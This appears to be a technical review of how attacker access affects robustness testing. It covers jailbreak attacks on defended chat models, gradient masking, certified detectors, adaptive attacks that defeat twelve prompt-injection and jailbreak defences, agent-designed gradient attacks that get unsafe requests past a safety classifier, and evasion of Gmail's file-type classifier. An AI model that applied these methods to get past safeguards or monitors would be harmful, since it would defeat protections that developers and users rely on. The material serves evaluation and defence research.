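Chen and colleagues kept the model, the defence and the attack the same and varied whether the attacker could take the defence into account. They tested three open-weight chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50 harmful requests. The attacker could add 20 tokens to each request. They measured robustness as the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase, so a reply of harmless nonsense would count as a successful attack.

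The attacker who didn't know about the defence optimised the added tokens against the undefended model, and the researchers then tested those tokens on the defended one. When the attacker did know about the defence, they ran every trial through the complete defended system.

Four of the defences are deterministic, so they treat the same input the same way every time. One, the perplexity filter, rejects improbable-looking text. The other three add material to the prompt: examples of refusals, a reminder to behave responsibly, or a protective text that its developers optimised beforehand. Two more defences are random. They replace or mask about a quarter of the tokens, then use another model to repair the text.

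Each cell in the table gives robustness with the defence hidden, then with the defence known:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 98% → 0% | 70% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Refusal examples | 96% → 0% | 94% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Reminder | 86% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| Optimised protective text | 86% → 0% | 98% → 2% | 100% → 0% |
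| Random replacement | 92% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 100% → 82% |
| Random masking | 86% → 86% | 100% → 88% | 100% → 80% |

The attack broke the undefended models on every request, so a weak search can't explain the high figures on the left of each arrow. The deterministic defences worked because the attacker had prepared for a different system. When the attacker searched against the defended system instead, measured robustness fell to 0% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and deterministic defence, and to 2% for the other.

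The paper calls the hidden-defence setting "black-box", but it is quite different from score-only access. The attacker has the undefended model's parameters but gets no feedback from the defended system, while a score-only attacker has no parameters but gets a score from the live system after every attempt. If a company puts a perplexity filter in front of its spam filter and lets rejections affect the returned score, the scores a spammer sees will reflect both filters, even if the spammer doesn't know about the perplexity filter. The hidden-defence results therefore don't show how well these defences would hold against score-only attackers, who might do considerably better.

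When the defence is hidden, measured robustness also depends heavily on the choice of attack. On Vicuna with the perplexity filter, robustness was 98% against the study's own attack but only 24% against MAC, an older method. A tester who chose the attack that worked best against the undefended model could easily have missed this weakness.

### Knowing the defence mattered more than gradients

The known-defence attack has full access but doesn't use gradients. At each step it makes 512 candidate texts by replacing one of the added tokens with a random token from the vocabulary. It then keeps a candidate with a low loss, where the loss is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the reply the attacker wants.

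Chen and colleagues tested which parts of this method mattered by changing one at a time. All the runs below used Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the perplexity filter, the same 50 requests and 100 steps. The figures are attack success rates:

| Version of the attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method, no gradients | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| Candidates chosen with gradients | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |
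| Every request started from the same text | 46% | 32% | 30% | 36.0% |
| Defence ignored during the search | 2% | 0% | 22% | 8.0% |

Attack success fell by 80 points when the attack ignored the defence. It fell by 45 points when the search went back to using gradients, drawing replacements from the 256 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, even though each step then needed an extra forward and backward pass. In this system, gradients were a worse guide than random guessing, possibly because of gradient masking.

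The size of the gradient effect is very uncertain. Success with gradients ranged from 4% to 82% across three runs, and in the third run it was lower than when the attack ignored the defence. The paper's 95% interval of 37 to 53 points for the drop comes from resampling the requests, so it doesn't capture how much the runs differ. The requests within a run also depend on each other, because the method starts each search from the text it found for the previous request, so one lucky or unlucky find could affect many later results.

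The harm from ignoring the defence is much clearer. The best run that ignored it reached only 22%, while the complete method never fell below 86%. Both findings come from one model with one defence, and a defence that blocks gradients less might give a different result.

If the finding holds more widely, the main advantage of full access is the number of candidates an attacker can test. The complete method needs the loss of each candidate, and the spam filter's confidence score provides the same kind of information, because the loss is $-\ln p$. A spammer with score-only access could therefore run a similar search, but 100 steps of 512 candidates would take 51,200 queries for a single message, or 512 days at 100 queries a day. On a copy of the filter, the same search of a 100-token email would take about 14 minutes at the GPU speed assumed earlier, with unrounded scores and no one watching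 the traffic.

### Random defences

The random defences kept 80% to 88% robustness even when the attacker knew about them. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters instead of tokens, kept 62% to 68%. Chen and colleagues don't believe these figures reflect real protection. A random defence returns a different result each time the search queries it, and their attack did not converge within 1,000 steps. They point out that adding a short phrase such as "do not answer this question" to a harmful request is enough to make a safety detector with random masking label it as safe.

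That example depends on what counts as a permitted change. A request followed by an instruction not to answer it may be harmless, in which case the detector is right. Similarly, a spam filter should probably deliver an email that quotes a fraudulent offer under the heading "Beware of this scam", even though the email contains the same words as the fraud.

The study's other attacks give firmer evidence. In one, which needs no search, Chen's group kept the defences hidden from the attacker and filled the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests. The random defences made Vicuna easier to break with this attack. The model resisted it 66% of the time with no defence, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement.

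This also upends the ranking of the defences. The next table gives Vicuna's lowest robustness across the six attacks that Chen's group ran with the defence hidden, and its robustness to their own attack with the defence known:

| Defence on Vicuna-7B | Hidden: lowest of six attacks | Known: one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised protective text | 82% | 0% |
| Refusal examples | 70% | 0% |
| Random masking | 30% | 86% |
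| Reminder | 26% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 24% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 16% | 82% |

A buyer would choose the optimised text based on the first column and random masking based on the second, but neither column gives the true worst case. An attacker who knows everything about random replacement could still use the list of examples, so 82% can't be that defence's robustness to a fully informed attacker who can choose any prompt. If the rules allow only 20 added tokens, the list of examples is too long to qualify, and 82% remains the best available upper bound, though the true figure could be far lower.

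### Certificates for random defences

For random defences, a proof that no small change can succeed gives a lower bound on worst-case robustness. Chen and colleagues proved such a bound for safety detectors, which label a request as harmful or harmless.

Suppose a detector makes many copies of a text, masks each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, and looks at the share of copies that appear harmful. Call that share $g(x)$ for the original text $x$, and let $x'$ be a version in which an attacker has replaced $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks happen to cover all $d$ of those positions, and the original and the altered text then give exactly the same masked copies. In the worst case, the detector gets every other copy wrong. The share can therefore fall by no more than the probability of those other copies:

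$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a detector that recognises every masked copy of the original, the guaranteed share is 10% after one replacement, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. If a majority of copies had to look harmful, the detector would have no guarantee against even one replacement. Chen's group set the threshold at 0.0046%, so about five harmful-looking copies in 100,000 are enough to flag a text.

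A threshold this low could flag harmless text, so the researchers chose it by testing harmless prompts, with 100,000 masked copies of each. If none of a prompt's copies looks harmful, the true rate of harmful-looking copies for that prompt is below 0.0046%, with 99% confidence. Because the threshold was chosen using these same prompts, the test doesn't establish how often the detector would falsely flag new ones.

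The table gives the average number of replacements that each detector provably withstands, wherever they occur in the text:

| Defence | GPT-4o detector | Llama-3-8B detector | Llama-2-7B detector | Vicuna-7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking (tokens) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

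These numbers could not be much higher because the requests are short. The researchers estimate that replacing about three well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning, and that a detector that tracked the meaning could withstand 2.12 replacements on average. The guarantees depend heavily on the low threshold. When the researchers raised it to 10%, the average number of guaranteed replacements fell to zero.

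In another test, with Llama-3-8B and $\beta = 0.25$, researchers kept the first ten tokens of each request fixed and added padding to the end. The detector provably withstood an average of 6.57 token replacements with random masking and 6.41 with random replacement. An attack that adds 20 tokens is well outside that range. The attack results and the certificates can't be combined into a single range for one system, because the attack results measure replies from a defended chat model and the certificates concern detectors.

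A certificate holds against an attacker with any level of access, because it covers every possible replacement within its range. The tester doesn't need the parameters either. The GPT-4o certificate came from running the detector on a million altered copies of each request and recording its classifications. But computing the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs. The method would also be of little use for the spam filter. A spammer who may replace ten words could reduce the guaranteed share to $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, even if each word were a single token. The method also doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which spammers use freely.

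### Two surveys of language-model attacks

In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 16 attacks on two groups of models. The "black-box" group was six models reached through a commercial interface, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the "white-box" group was five smaller open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. These 16 attacks need only the interface, so the attacker's access is the same for both groups and the comparison can't show the effect of access. One of the "black-box" models, DeepSeek-V3, also has public weights.

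The attacks turned harmless replies into harmful ones at nearly the same rate in both groups, 20.4% for the models behind an interface and 21.2% for the open ones. But on 20.3% of requests, the open models gave a harmful answer to the plain request and not to the version rewritten by the attack, compared with 4.2% for the other group. In some cases, the smaller models couldn't understand the rewritten request.

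Subtracting one effect from the other gives a net increase in harmful answers of about 16 points for the models behind an interface and about 1 point for the open ones. The net figure alone makes the open models look almost immune to these attacks, although the attacks caused new failures in them just as often. The spam filter avoids part of this problem because it returns a label and doesn't have to carry out a garbled request. But a tester who counts only the overall change in accuracy could make a similar mistake, since some rewordings will correct the filter's errors while others cause new ones.

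Hong and colleagues also ran four attacks that need full access, but only on the open models. Comparing each model's worst result would therefore compare the worst of 20 attacks on an open model with the worst of 16 on a closed one, so the open models could look weaker just because they faced more attacks. One defence appeared to help or do harm depending on which automatic judge was used. Attacks that use a second language model seemed to have an advantage on the open models, but this reversed when the researchers left out one of those attacks.

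*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another survey with the same short title, lists the access that each of 34 attacks requires. Six need full access, three need queries plus a surrogate model, and 25 need queries alone. The kind of text an attack produces tends to vary with the access it needs. All six full-access attacks choose individual tokens, and two of them also work on the prompt as a whole. Of the 25 query-only attacks, 23 work only on whole prompts. If full-access attacks did better or worse than the rest, the cause could be either the gradients or the strange strings of tokens.

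The survey by Xu and colleagues groups attacks that read output probabilities with attacks that use gradients, because both follow a numerical signal from the model. That makes sense for describing how attacks work, but comparing the survey's classes can't show what a tester gains by moving from scores to gradients.

### Model size

Whether a large base model makes a spam filter safer than a small one depends partly on the attack. However, the studies differ in so many other ways that the attacker's level of access may not explain their different results.

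In the image study, larger models with basic adversarial training resisted both main attacks better. From ResNet18 to WideResNet50, AutoAttack's success fell by about 8 points and Square Attack's by about 5. The transfer attacks showed no such trend, and several succeeded slightly more often against the larger model. With the heavier training recipe, more than doubling the number of parameters lowered AutoAttack's success by 1 to 2 points and Square Attack's by 0.1 to 0.3. Djilani and colleagues conclude that size had no effect on restricted attacks among these models. But AutoAttack's success fell so little that a proportional drop for Square Attack would have been hard to notice.

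The training recipe mattered much more than size. AutoAttack succeeded on 42.87% of images for WideResNet50 and 28.01% for ConvNeXt-B, although the two models are similar in size. They also differ in architecture, so training may not explain the whole gap.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) studied text classifiers that detect misinformation. The tasks were fact-checking and spotting rumours, propaganda and one-sided news. The attacks changed words or characters without using gradients. Modern large language models were often easier to fool than older and smaller classifiers, and attacks on Google's Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT.

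This seems to conflict with the full-access results in which larger models were more robust, such as the steady improvement with size that Yang and colleagues found for OPT on film reviews. But BERT and Gemma differ in more than size. BERT processes text in both directions, while Gemma processes it from left to right, and their training data differed. The OPT models belong to one family, which removes most of these differences. The tasks and permitted edits also varied between the studies. Any of these factors could explain the disagreement, even if gradients played no part.

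Results from full-access tests are also inconsistent with one another, as the irregular size trends for OPT on other datasets and for the Pythia spam classifiers showed. None of these studies isolates the effect of access for text, which would require running a score-only attack and a gradient attack on every size of one model family, with the same permitted changes and comparable budgets.

### Which conclusions change

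The table compares the main conclusions under narrower and fuller access and lists the other differences that could explain each change. It includes the safety-trained Qwen3 model from the study of attack costs.

| Conclusion | Narrower access | Fuller access | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of robustness: hardened ResNet18 | Square Attack succeeds on 20.58% of images | AutoAttack succeeds on 50.53% | AutoAttack normally includes a longer Square Attack |
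| Level of robustness: chat models with deterministic defences | 70% to 100% when the attacker doesn't know the defence | 0% to 2% when the attacker does | Little else, but the narrower case is not score-only |
| Ranking: seven hardened image models | Square Attack gives the same order as AutoAttack | Same order | Search budgets |
| Ranking: combined image model | Easiest of nine to break with BASES and ordinary surrogates | Hardest of nine to break with AutoAttack | The result depends on the choice of surrogates |
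| Ranking: defences on Vicuna | Optimised protective text is best | Random masking is best | Different attacks and permitted changes; randomness disrupts the search |
| Ranking: Qwen3-4B before and after safety training | Safer after training against prompt rewriting | Less safe after training against GCG | Natural language compared with strings of odd tokens |
| Effect of size: image models with heavier training | Almost none under Square Attack | Slight improvement under AutoAttack | Both differences are small |
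| Effect of size: text classifiers | Large language models often easier to fool than BERT | Larger models sometimes harder to fool within a family | Architecture, training data, tasks and permitted edits |

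## When full access gives false assurance

A tester with access to a model's parameters can run a gradient attack, see it fail and wrongly conclude that the model is robust. This happens under gradient masking, where the model has failures that its gradients do not lead to but a different search may find. Gradient masking may explain why Chen and colleagues' attack on a defended Llama model worked better with random tokens than with tokens chosen by gradient.

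### How gradients stop being useful

A very confident model can mask its own gradients. Suppose the spam filter computes a raw number $z$, called a logit, and converts it to a spam probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The label is "spam" whenever $z$ is positive. Let $x$ measure how far a rewording has moved the email in some direction, and suppose that

$$z = 200\,(0.4 - x).$$

For the original email, $x = 0$ and $z = 80$, so $p$ falls short of 1 by only about $1.8 \times 10^{-35}$. At $x = 0.5$, $z = -20$ and the filter labels the email legitimate with near certainty. A successful rewording is therefore close by, but the gradient of the loss $L = -\ln p$ at the original email is

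$$\frac{dL}{dx} = 200\,(1-p) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-33}.$$

GPU arithmetic normally rounds $p$ to exactly 1 here, which makes the gradient zero. Every swap then has an estimated effect of zero, so a shortlist based on the gradient is no better than a random one. The loss stays flat until $x$ is close to 0.4, then climbs steeply.

Dividing the logit by 200 fixes this. The sign of $z$ stays the same for every $x$, so the filter gives every email the same label as before. But $p$ at the original email is now 0.60 and the gradient is 0.40, which an attack can easily follow.

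Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published image defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero until they rescaled the logits. They also proposed a loss that rescaling cannot affect:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{b - a}{m_1 - m_3}.$$

Here $a$ is the correct label's logit, $b$ is the highest logit of any other label, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves the fraction unchanged, because its top and bottom scale equally. The spam filter has only two labels, so it has no third logit, but its tester can attack $z$ directly. In the example, $z$ has a slope of $-200$ everywhere, including where the loss is flat.

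Saturation can weaken score-only attacks too. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, rescaled the logits of a classifier of film-review sentences to make it overconfident, which left every label the same. Its average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, and its accuracy on unaltered text stayed at 88.96%. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that uses only scores, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, so the classifier looked three times as robust.

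Training can cause the same illusion by accident. One published form of adversarial training made the classifier almost 100% confident, and its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. When they recalibrated the confidence of such models, most of the apparent robustness disappeared, so they advise testers to rescale the logits in every robustness evaluation. The company can rescale its own filter's logits, but a spammer who sees only "1.00" cannot, so saturation may hinder that spammer for a while without removing any of the filter's weak points.

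Some defences break the gradient by adding a step that has no derivative. Suppose the company installs a spelling corrector that turns "fr3e" back into "free" before the filter reads the email. The backward pass can't go through it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around such steps by running the real step in the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the step $g$ changes its input only slightly, the approximation can simply leave the input alone, which gives

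$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

For the spam filter, the tester would compute the gradient at the corrected email, use it to choose swaps, and then run the result through both the corrector and the filter.

Randomness causes a different problem. If the model makes random changes to each input, a gradient from one run fits only that run's random choices. Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many runs instead. This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

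$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla f(t(x)),$$

where $t$ is one random change. They averaged ten gradients per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and cut its accuracy to zero.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in sequence, as when one model cleans up an image before another classifies it. A spam filter could have this problem if a second language model paraphrased each email before the filter classified it. The smooth approximation works here too, because it lets the attacker skip the whole sequence in the backward pass.

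The table compares the accuracy that the designers of several image defences reported under attack with what remained after Athalye and colleagues adapted the attack:

| Defence | Obstacle to gradients | Designers' result | After adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros) | No derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | No derivative | 80% | 30% |
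| Image quilting and similar transformations | No derivative, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans up the image first) | Long sequence of computations | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence considered an attack that covered more of its random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the model look much stronger but left it weaker.

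### Warning signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust against an attacker with full access, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

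They also listed five signs that something is wrong with a gradient attack:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to the parameters succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient attack finds none.
- Loosening the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.

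The designers' own results for thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs. Accuracy was 80% under their full-access attack but 67% on attack images prepared on a different model.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that if gradient-free attacks do better than white-box ones, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. They recommend comparing the attacks on each input as well as on average, because there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. If gradient-free attacks do no better, gradients may still be masked, because some forms of masking stop those attacks too.

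Other researchers began to treat the five signs as a complete test, and declared a defence free of masking if it showed none of them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had included a similar warning with the original list.

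The rule is also weaker evidence for text than for images, because a word swap can be too long a jump for the first-order estimate to be accurate, even if nothing masks the gradient. A gradient attack on the spam filter could therefore lose to random swaps for either reason. To investigate, the company could compare the estimated and exact changes in loss for a few hundred swaps. Estimates all close to zero would suggest saturation, while estimates that are accurate for close neighbours but poor for distant words would suggest that the jumps are too long.

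### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Djilani and colleagues later used, so that testers wouldn't have to guess which attack suits a model. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and then brings it back within the permitted limit. One uses the ordinary loss and the other uses DLR. Both start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, so testers don't have to choose a step size. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is Square Attack.

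They ran it on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the models. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Model | No attack | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
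|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry et al., CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang et al., CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao et al., CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Madry et al., MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

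A tester who used only the ordinary loss on Pang's model would have reported 89% robustness. Changing the loss lowers that to zero, with the same weights and access. On Xiao's model, FAB never succeeded, and the score-only attack beat all three gradient attacks. In the main results, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack on nine of 46 models, eight of them trained on MNIST. The margins on MNIST were mostly a few points, which could come from the limited number of steps or from masking.

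Square Attack was a poor substitute for gradient attacks on many other models. On one randomised classifier, it reduced accuracy from 82.39% to 78.61%, while a gradient attack that averaged 20 gradients per step reduced it to 48.81%. Carlini and colleagues had already identified randomised models as the most common kind of model that defeats gradient-free attacks.

Full access also permits attacks that use the parameters without following a gradient. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes one such attack, for networks that are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Inside one region, a standard optimisation method can find the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The attack searched 400 or 500 regions this way and kept the smallest change it found. On several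 adversarially trained and provably robust models, it altered the label with much smaller changes than the established gradient attacks did. Most language models aren't linear in this way, so the method would not transfer directly to the spam filter.

### Testing the attack itself

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks before anyone trusts a failed attack. The tester can double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises, which would mean the attack had stopped too early. The tester can also remove the defence or fix its random choices, and confirm that the attack then works. A newly invented attack should break models already known to be weak. For the spam filter, one quick check is to let the attack replace the entire email, which should always succeed because a harmless message ought to get through.

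Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, went further by planting failures for the attack to find. For each image, their test works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and others right at its edge.
2. Run the copies through the original network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If it separates them perfectly, each edge copy is a known failure within the permitted limit.
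4. Run the original attack on the new classifier, along with a random search of about the same size.

The attack passes if it finds a failure for at least 95% of the images. Most of the network stays the same, so whatever hinders the attack on the original model will probably hinder it on the modified one too.

In 11 of 13 published defences, the designers' own attack did not pass a test of whether it could find planted failures. One attack found them only 4% of the time because a software error let part of the model change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found them every time and cut the original defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence used a detector to reject altered images, but its designers' attack ignored the detector. An attack on both the model and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

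Two faulty evaluations passed the test anyway. In one, the attack was sound, but the designers had set it to move inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. In the other, the planted failures were too easy, and random search found them more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with failures that are very hard to find, making them easier until the attack succeeds, and then checking that random search still does much worse.

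The company could adapt this to its filter by replacing the altered images with permitted rewordings. The filter represents each email as several thousand numbers before its last layer, so a new last layer could probably separate a few hundred rewordings perfectly. If the gradient attack then missed the planted rewordings and a random search found them, the attack's failure on the real filter would be very weak evidence that the filter is robust.

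### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) found that researchers evaluating language models had returned to practices that Athalye and colleagues had criticised. The researchers tested defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a standard attack without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to do something its developer forbids, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads while doing a task for a user.

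They used four families of adaptive attack:

- **Gradients.** GCG, the token search described earlier, with the loss of the defended model as its guide.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes an attack, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. Training on 32 sessions per example makes it better at producing high-scoring attacks.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. Each search may use up to 800 queries.
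- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to break each defence. The table gives the results. The results for search attacks are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and MELON, which was tested on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
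|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
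| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
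| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates close to zero. The tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't rank the defences. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

The results were less lopsided on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. A fixed attack from the benchmark never succeeded against that model, with or without a defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have reported no failures.

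Human attackers did better still. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had tried, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Nearly all of these successes came without gradients. The search used the target's outputs and the confidence score of any separate classifier. For several defences, the reinforcement-learning attack also used the probability that the target gave to the desired reply. But the attackers often knew about the defence. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

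Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably and converting embeddings back into tokens makes the attacks brittle. But they ran a gradient attack on only one defence, RPO, where it came within two points of reinforcement learning. They may well be right, but their judgement rests more on earlier experience with these attacks than on a comparison in this study.

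The study also shows that attacks without gradients can give misleading results. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack scored badly until about midway through training, then improved quickly once it had found a few partial successes. A tester who stopped early would have reported a strong defence. Against StruQ, the attack at one point earned high scores just by repeating a phrase many times. This made the model likely to echo the phrase, but it was little evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

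### Better gradient attacks on text

More recent work suggests that the attack algorithms caused part of the unreliability. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new gradient attacks, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing attack got 19 past the model, and the best new attacks from two separate runs got 30 and 32.

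Every attack had the same access and the same budget of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, about 50 minutes on the GPU assumed earlier, so the rise in measured success rate from 48% to 80% came entirely from a better algorithm. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, so the older full-access tests had missed failures that known techniques could find.

The agents also developed attacks designed to make three smaller models output random strings of tokens. Without further adjustment, the best of these attacks succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing attack after tuning. The task was to make the model output one particular word, which is simpler than the tasks in Nasr's study, so comparing this 100% with the 96% from Nasr's search does not show which kind of attack is stronger.

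An attacker can also use gradients without taking any from the target. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trains a separate language model to write attacks, using the target's replies to tell better attempts from worse ones. The gradients adjust the attacking model's parameters, so masking the target's gradients doesn't interfere with them. The attacking model also writes tokens directly, so the method doesn't have to convert an optimized embedding into a real word.

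### Full access includes the score-only attacks

Score-only attacks sometimes beat gradient attacks, yet full access is supposed to be the stronger position. The two facts are compatible because a gradient attack is only one of the options that full access allows, and score-only attacks are among the others. If $R_G$ is robust accuracy under a gradient attack and $R_S$ is robust accuracy under a score-only attack, then counting an email as broken when either attack succeeds gives

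$$R_{G \text{ or } S} \le \min(R_G, R_S).$$

The tester gets this guarantee only by running both kinds of attack. On Xiao's image model, robust accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient attack and 20.44% under Square Attack. It fell to 18.50% under the full set of attacks because the gradient attacks broke some images that Square Attack had missed.

Adding a score-only attack takes the company little extra computation. A search with 2,000 queries on its own copy of the filter would take less than 1% of the computation of a 500-step GCG run with 512 candidates per step. If the company has a fixed compute budget, it can make room for the search by running four fewer GCG steps.

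Running both gradient-based and score-based attacks is still not enough when the same obstacle, such as saturation or randomness, can stop both. With full access, the company can find out which part of the system is stopping the attack by reading the logits behind a score of 1.00, switching off the filter's random changes, or bypassing the spelling corrector. A tester who sees only the finished system's scores can't do any of this, and may have no way to tell a robust filter from one whose weaknesses are hard to find.

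## Which access assumption fits the risk a practitioner faces

A score-only search may miss some of the spam filter's weak points. Whether that puts the company at risk depends on whether a spammer could find the ones it missed. Four cases cover most deployments:

| Case | What an attacker sees | Does a score-only test understate the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The parameters and architecture, and so the gradients | Yes, whenever a full-access search finds more, because the attacker can run the same search |
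| Private fine-tune of a public model | The base model's parameters, plus whatever the service returns | Often, because the attacker can prepare inputs on the base model |
| Closed model behind an interface | Scores, or only labels or text | Probably not by much, if the attacker has the tester's query budget and no similar model |
| Insider or thief with the weights | Everything, perhaps including secret keys and hidden defences | Yes, for the same reason as with released weights |

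The spam filter is a private fine-tune of a public model, and if someone stole it, it would belong in the last row. Public weights matter to owners of private systems because attacks often transfer between similar models.

### Gmail's malware scanner

A service can look closed from outside and still run on public weights. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues studied Gmail's malware detection and guessed that its file-type classifier, Magika, had the same parameters as the version Google had released. They confirmed this by sending several files through Gmail, with permission, and comparing the results. Anyone who made the same guess would have had full access to that part of the system.

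Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each attachment, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who fools it can get a malicious PDF routed to the wrong malware scanner. When the attack was allowed to damage the file, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. Nasr's group then limited the attack to bytes that other programs ignore, such as comments, so that the files would still open and run. The attack then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. With no cap on the number of changes, it succeeded every time on all seven formats tested.

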